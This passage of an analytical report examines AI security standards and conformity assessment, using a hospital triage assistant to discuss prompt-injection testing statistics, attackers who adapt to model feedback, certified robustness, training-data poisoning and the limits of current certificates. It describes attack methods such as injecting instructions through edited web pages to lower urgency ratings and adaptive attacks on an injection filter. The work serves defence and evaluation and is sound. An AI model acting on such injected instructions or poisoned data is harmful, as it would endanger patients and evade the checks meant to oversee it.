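| Process | Reads the records of threat-model reviews and interviews the staff who took part | Yes |
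| Mechanism | Asks the appointment server to cancel another patient's booking and confirms that it refuses | For a sample of controls, if the assistant is within the certificate's scope |
| Resistance | Tries to make the assistant rate chest pain as non-urgent | No |

### What certificates cover

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for managing AI, as ISO/IEC 27001 does for managing information security. Under both, auditors check that the organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls, makes people responsible for them and corrects mistakes. They also look for evidence that a sample of the controls works. The organisation chooses what the certificate covers, so a hospital could certify its data centre and leave out its AI assistant.

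Neither certificate requires anyone to attack a model. The Common Criteria, the scheme for evaluating products under ISO/IEC 15408, comes closer because its evaluation method, ISO/IEC 18045 (2026), includes independent testing and a search for vulnerabilities. But the evaluators' verdict applies to the version they tested, so if a hospital retunes its model every month, the verdict does not cover the retuned versions.

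prEN 18282, the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, mentions management systems only in an annex of recommended controls. A provider could follow the standard without either certificate, and holding both would not show that its system conforms.

### Three hundred failed attacks

Suppose a tester tries 300 times to inject instructions into the assistant, and every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability p of success, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

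(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / 300 = 1%.

The test is therefore compatible with any success rate from zero to about 1%. At 10,000 hostile requests a day, a 1% rate means about 100 successes a day. The tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a success to lower the upper bound to one success a day.

Software can make 30,000 attempts. The main difficulty is that the attempts also have to be independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the 300 attempts are 10 techniques in 30 wordings each, and all the wordings of a technique succeed or fail together. The tester then has 10 independent results instead of 300, and the upper bound rises to 26%.

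Randomness in the model also makes testing harder. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input. An injection that works one time in a hundred will usually fail if a tester tries it once, but an attacker who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success.

### Attackers who learn from failure

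The calculation also assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next, but p can rise if an attacker learns from earlier attempts. For example, a lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, so 300 random guesses will probably all fail, and a tester would correctly report a success rate below 1% for random guessing. But if the lock clicks whenever one dial is in the right position, someone who listens for the clicks can open it in at most 40 tries, so the tester's rate doesn't apply to them.

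An attacker can learn a lot from how a language model responds. The model may refuse outright, follow half of an instruction or explain which rule prevented it from helping. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks on the filter PIGuard needed even less feedback, only whether an attempt had succeeded or failed.

Attackers can also reuse a wording that works. All of the next day's 10,000 requests can contain it, so the hospital might see no successful attacks for months and then thousands in an afternoon, and an average rate would describe neither period well.

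A better test treats each team's whole campaign as one trial. Every team gets the same budget of time and attempts, sees the assistant's answers and adapts as it likes, and the result is the share of teams that succeed. This accounts for testers learning as they go, because the learning happens within each campaign. However, each campaign takes a lot of work, which limits how many can be run. If 20 teams each spent a week and all failed, the 95% upper bound on the share of such teams that would succeed is still 14%. A team with more time or a new idea might also do better than any of them.

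### What certified robustness proves

Certified robustness replaces testing against a sample of attacks with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a model's answer. The proof holds no matter how much the attacker learns.

Randomised smoothing is a well-known method for images. Suppose the hospital wants a program that sorts photographs of rashes:

1. The program makes many copies of the photograph and adds random noise to each.
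2. The model classifies every copy, and the most common answer wins.
3. From the size of the majority, the program calculates how far anyone would have to change the photograph before another answer could win.

If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability P, the certified distance is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(P),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and P = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each of which runs from 0 to 1. Because the program estimates P from samples, the certificate also has a small chance of error.

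A distance of 0.64 is very small. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and spreading the permitted change evenly over them alters each by less than half of one brightness step on an ordinary screen. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each colour value there by 0.5 produces a distance of about 17, roughly 27 times the limit.

Each certificate shows that the model's answer stays the same when one particular photograph is changed slightly, but not that the answer is correct. In 2022, a group led by Carlini certified correct answers for 71% of a standard set of images, for changes up to a distance of 0.5.

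Text is harder because a small edit can change the meaning. Removing "no" from "no chest pain", for example, should change the rating. Researchers can certify some models against a limited number of word substitutions, but the attacker who edits a guideline page can write a whole paragraph.

A different kind of certificate covers poisoned training data. A program uses each record's hash to assign it to one of 1,000 groups, trains a separate model on each group and takes a majority vote. Each false record can affect only one model. If the vote is 750 to 250 for "urgent", the dishonest clerk's 200 false records could change at most 200 votes, and "urgent" would still win by 550 to 450. But if the hospital has 100,000 records, each model learns from only about 100, which is probably too few for useful triage.

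Good design can reduce how much the hospital has to prove about the model. If ordinary software accepts only "urgent", "soon" or "routine" from the model that reads web pages, an assessor can check what the rest of the system does with each answer. Part of the assessment then shifts from whether the model resists attack to how a mechanism works, which is much easier to establish.

### The testing clause of prEN 18282

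According to its scope, CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026) provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. The clause on testing is about three pages long, and its acceptance criteria fill less than one page.

The clause covers some of the right subjects, including which events in a system's life call for new tests. It also covers what testers assume the attacker knows, so an assessor could ask whether the testers received the assistant's answers and adapted to them.

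The acceptance criteria look like the weak point. Less than a page is too little to set a number of attempts, an attacker's budget and a tolerable success rate for every attack on every kind of high-risk system, so providers will probably have to supply the figures. prEN 18228, the companion draft on risk management, takes that approach. According to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, it requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. "Objective" then means that an assessor can check the criteria, but two providers may still choose very different ones.

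Bisconti and Galisai make a good case against universal figures in general standards, since a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the methods and sector profiles add the figures. A clinical profile, for example, could set the minimum share of urgent cases that a triage system must recognise.

Much of what they recommend doesn't depend on the sector, though, and a general standard could require it now:

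- Safety-relevant results come with confidence intervals, and laboratories report how much results vary between runs and between types of hardware.
- Providers supply a test environment in which outsiders can repeat the tests.
- People from outside the development team carry out the adversarial tests.
- Providers decide in advance which changes to the system require a new evaluation.

Bisconti and Galisai accept that repeating every test after every change could cost too much. They propose that standards separate what a provider can monitor continuously from what needs periodic testing or a full reassessment.

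For the triage assistant, a checkable criterion might combine a large automatic test with a smaller number of attacks by human testers. Before testing, the hospital would specify in writing that none of 3,000 varied injections may lower the urgency of a listed dangerous symptom. If the attempts are independent and none succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.1% at 95% confidence. Five outside testers would also get 40 hours each and access to every answer. Any successful attack would stop the release, and the hospital would repeat the testing after any change to the model, system prompt or approved websites. Stating the number of injections would allow an assessor to challenge it as too low.

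### ENISA's nine gaps in December 2026

Bezombes and colleagues warned in ENISA's 2023 review that assessors lacked standardised tools as well as skills. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report, reviews methods and tools for assessing the conformity of AI but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. A body could meet them without employing anyone who can attack a language model. For most of the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the skills of its staff matter just as much.

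The table compares the nine gaps of March 2023 with the texts available in December 2026.

| Gap in 2023 | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terminology | Partly closed | prEN 18282 and ISO/IEC 27090 define data poisoning in nearly the same way, but EU laws still define "risk" differently |
| Guidance on applying software standards to AI | Closed | *ISO/IEC 27090* has a clause on it and an annex on AI versions of conventional attacks; ETSI and NIST also have finished guidance |
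| Hardware, infrastructure and processes | Partly closed | ETSI has a specification for AI computing platforms, but the most detailed hardware requirements are in the draft SL5 standard |
| Opaque models | Open | No standard offers a reliable way to find a backdoor by inspecting the weights |
| Certificates for organisations, not systems | Partly closed | prEN 18282 covers particular systems but is a draft; the only cited AI Act standard is about quality management |
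| Immature research on evasion, poisoning and continuous learning | Open | Proofs cover small changes, and prEN 18282 allows alternatives where a technique is not attainable |
| Traceability of data and models | Partly closed | Formats for signatures and bills of materials exist, but publishers often leave out a model's parent |
| Metrics and testing | Open | prEN 18282 lists types of test, but no standard in force sets a general pass mark for resistance to attack |
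| Competence of assessors | Partly closed | Requirements exist for certifiers of management systems, but they do not cover attacking a model |

One gap is closed, five are partly closed and three are open. Committees have made the most progress where they needed to agree on terms, formats or procedures. Closing any of the three open gaps depends on research that can show what a learned model will do with untested inputs.

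Some scores are debatable. The gap in testing might count as partly closed if drafts are treated as finished, and on a stricter reading the gap in guidance might count as closed only for organisations with the staff to apply it.

The committees also seem to have acted on one of ENISA's organisational concerns, that standards from the AI and cybersecurity fields would conflict. According to CEN-CENELEC, a working group called "Joint standardization on Cybersecurity for AI systems" drafted prEN 18282.

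### How experts ranked standards

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) compared work on standards with other ways to improve AI security. The study began with a preliminary list of 60 projects and five interviews, for which 30 people had been invited. Fourteen experts then met in a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added projects to the list and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and researchers counted existing work on it.

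The researchers converted the five ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so that a top rating counted ten times as much as the next one. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The "+ 1" stands for the new project, which shares the credit equally with those already under way.

AI security standards rank seventh for cost-effectiveness in the published top ten. They rank eighth by raw score, because the table omits protocols for auditing AI companies and systems, which scored higher. For importance, standards scored 32.5 and missed the top ten, ranking joint twelfth at best.

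| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Hub for AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |
| Auditing protocols | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for top-tier red teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| AI security standards | 32.50 | 0.54 |

Auditing protocols scored only a little higher than standards for importance but more than three times as high for cost-effectiveness. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives about 21 for auditing and 60 for standards. The higher ratio for standards means that the experts expected them to take more effort, the researchers found more people already working on them, or both. This fits the current situation, in which ETSI, ISO/IEC, NIST and CEN-CENELEC all have standards projects but assessors still have few agreed ways to check the results.

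Small changes in the ratings could change the ranks. If all 14 participants rated standards, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would have raised the average by 6.4 points and moved standards up to sixth place for importance. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were small, that they recruited participants through professional networks and that the scale may amplify extreme ratings.

Their criteria for a useful standard are more valuable than its rank. Organisations should be able to tell which requirements apply to them and why. Requirements should refer to measurable properties, such as how quickly a monitor detects an attack and how often it raises a false alarm. A standard should cover the whole system, including its exposure to conventional attacks, and should draw on what governments and large companies know about attacks that never become public. Its makers should review it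 regularly and explain how to handle threats it doesn't yet cover.

Neither ETSI's baseline nor prEN 18282 meets all the criteria. ETSI's baseline is broad but often lacks measurable properties. prEN 18282 links each measure to a threat, which helps a provider understand why the measure applies, but it leaves conventional security to other standards.

Several authors could profit from the recommendations. Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells red teaming, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments. Lahav and Omer Nevo co-founded the company and own shares in it. According to the disclosure statement, more standards, auditing protocols and red-teaming specifications could enlarge Irregular's market, and Irregular's researchers helped design the method. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded a company that sells monitoring tools for agents.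 RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and told them to look for bias.

These interests don't make the recommendations wrong, and people who test AI systems for a living probably know what is missing. But the study is evidence of what a small group of experts would do first, and it doesn't measure whether standards prevent attacks.

### Whether standards can keep pace

ISO/IEC 27090 took more than four years to develop. Work began in 2022. According to ISO/IEC, the vote on a committee draft closed on 21 March 2024, and the vote on the next draft had closed by 10 July 2025. A final draft followed in March 2026, according to ISO/IEC's schedule, and ISO/IEC (2026) published the standard on 14 October. The scope may have narrowed during development, since the 2024 draft referred to "threats and failures" and the 2025 draft to "threats and compromises".

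Souly and colleagues published their finding about the number of poisoned documents three months after the 2025 entry. A month after the standard appeared, Clarke and colleagues reported that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. Readers will need other sources for the latest research on poisoning.

In ISO27001security's blog post *AI security standard 27090*, the consultancy IsecT writes that an ISO standard takes three years or more to produce, while the risks change daily. IsecT also defends the committee, arguing that such a fluid field is extremely difficult to standardise and that ISO improves its standards over successive editions until the best become stable platforms.

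Voting is not the main cause of the delay. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, by adamleonsmith, explains that national bodies had 12 weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, to vote and comment on the AI Act's quality management standard. It took about 41 months to get from the Commission's request to its citation of that standard. JRC, the Commission's research centre, reported in 2024 that committees had often struggled to agree on which standards to write and what they should cover. Skipping a final vote does not address that disagreement.

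ETSI was faster, turning the British code into a European Standard in 11 months, partly because it started from a finished text and left out most figures. Standards can stay current when they describe things that change slowly. Least privilege, for example, dates from 1975 and still limits what a manipulated assistant can do. A list of current injection techniques would be out of date by the time national bodies had voted on it, so it belongs in a test library that experts can update every month. The standard can require providers to use the current version and record which one they used.

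### Whether baselines reduce incidents

Even a timely standard may not make anyone safer. ETSI's baseline has been a European Standard for only a year, which is too short to gather good evidence on incidents, so the closest comparison comes from conventional security.

Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme launched in 2014, covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and malware defences. At the ordinary level, an organisation answers questions and an assessor reviews the answers. At the "Plus" level, an assessor also tests its computers. The UK government reports that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance.

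That is a large difference, but organisations choose whether to get certified, and careful ones are more likely to do so. Suppose 1% of 1,000 careful firms and 10% of 1,000 careless firms make a claim each year. Suppose also that 800 of the careful firms and 100 of the careless ones get certified, and that the certificate has no effect.

| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Claims | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
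| Certified | 800 | 100 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 2.0% |
| Not certified | 200 | 900 | 2 + 90 = 92 | 8.4% |

Certified firms make 76% fewer claims in this example, although the scheme prevented none. The real figure is higher, at 92%, and the controls do block common attacks, so they probably account for some of the difference. The insurance data alone can't show how much. Firms may also differ in size, in the data they hold, and in how readily they claim.

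Testing the controls directly avoids this problem. In 2015, researchers at Lancaster University assessed the Cyber Essentials controls against 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet, and found that the controls at least partly mitigated the great majority. This is good evidence that the controls work against common attacks. It doesn't show that certified firms keep them working all year, or that the controls would stop an attacker with a new method.

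The same reasoning supports some parts of an AI baseline more than others. Hash checks and restricted accounts stop specific known attacks, and assessors can test them directly. A requirement to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks has no comparable record, because organisations can meet it in very different ways.

A fairer test of a whole baseline would randomize who adopts it first. For example, a health service that could help only half its hospitals adopt it this year could choose them by lottery and compare incidents in the two groups. If 10% of hospitals normally had a serious incident in a year and the baseline halved that, the trial would need about 430 hospitals in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Every hospital would also have to look for incidents equally hard, because those with better logs under the baseline could detect attacks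 that the others would miss.
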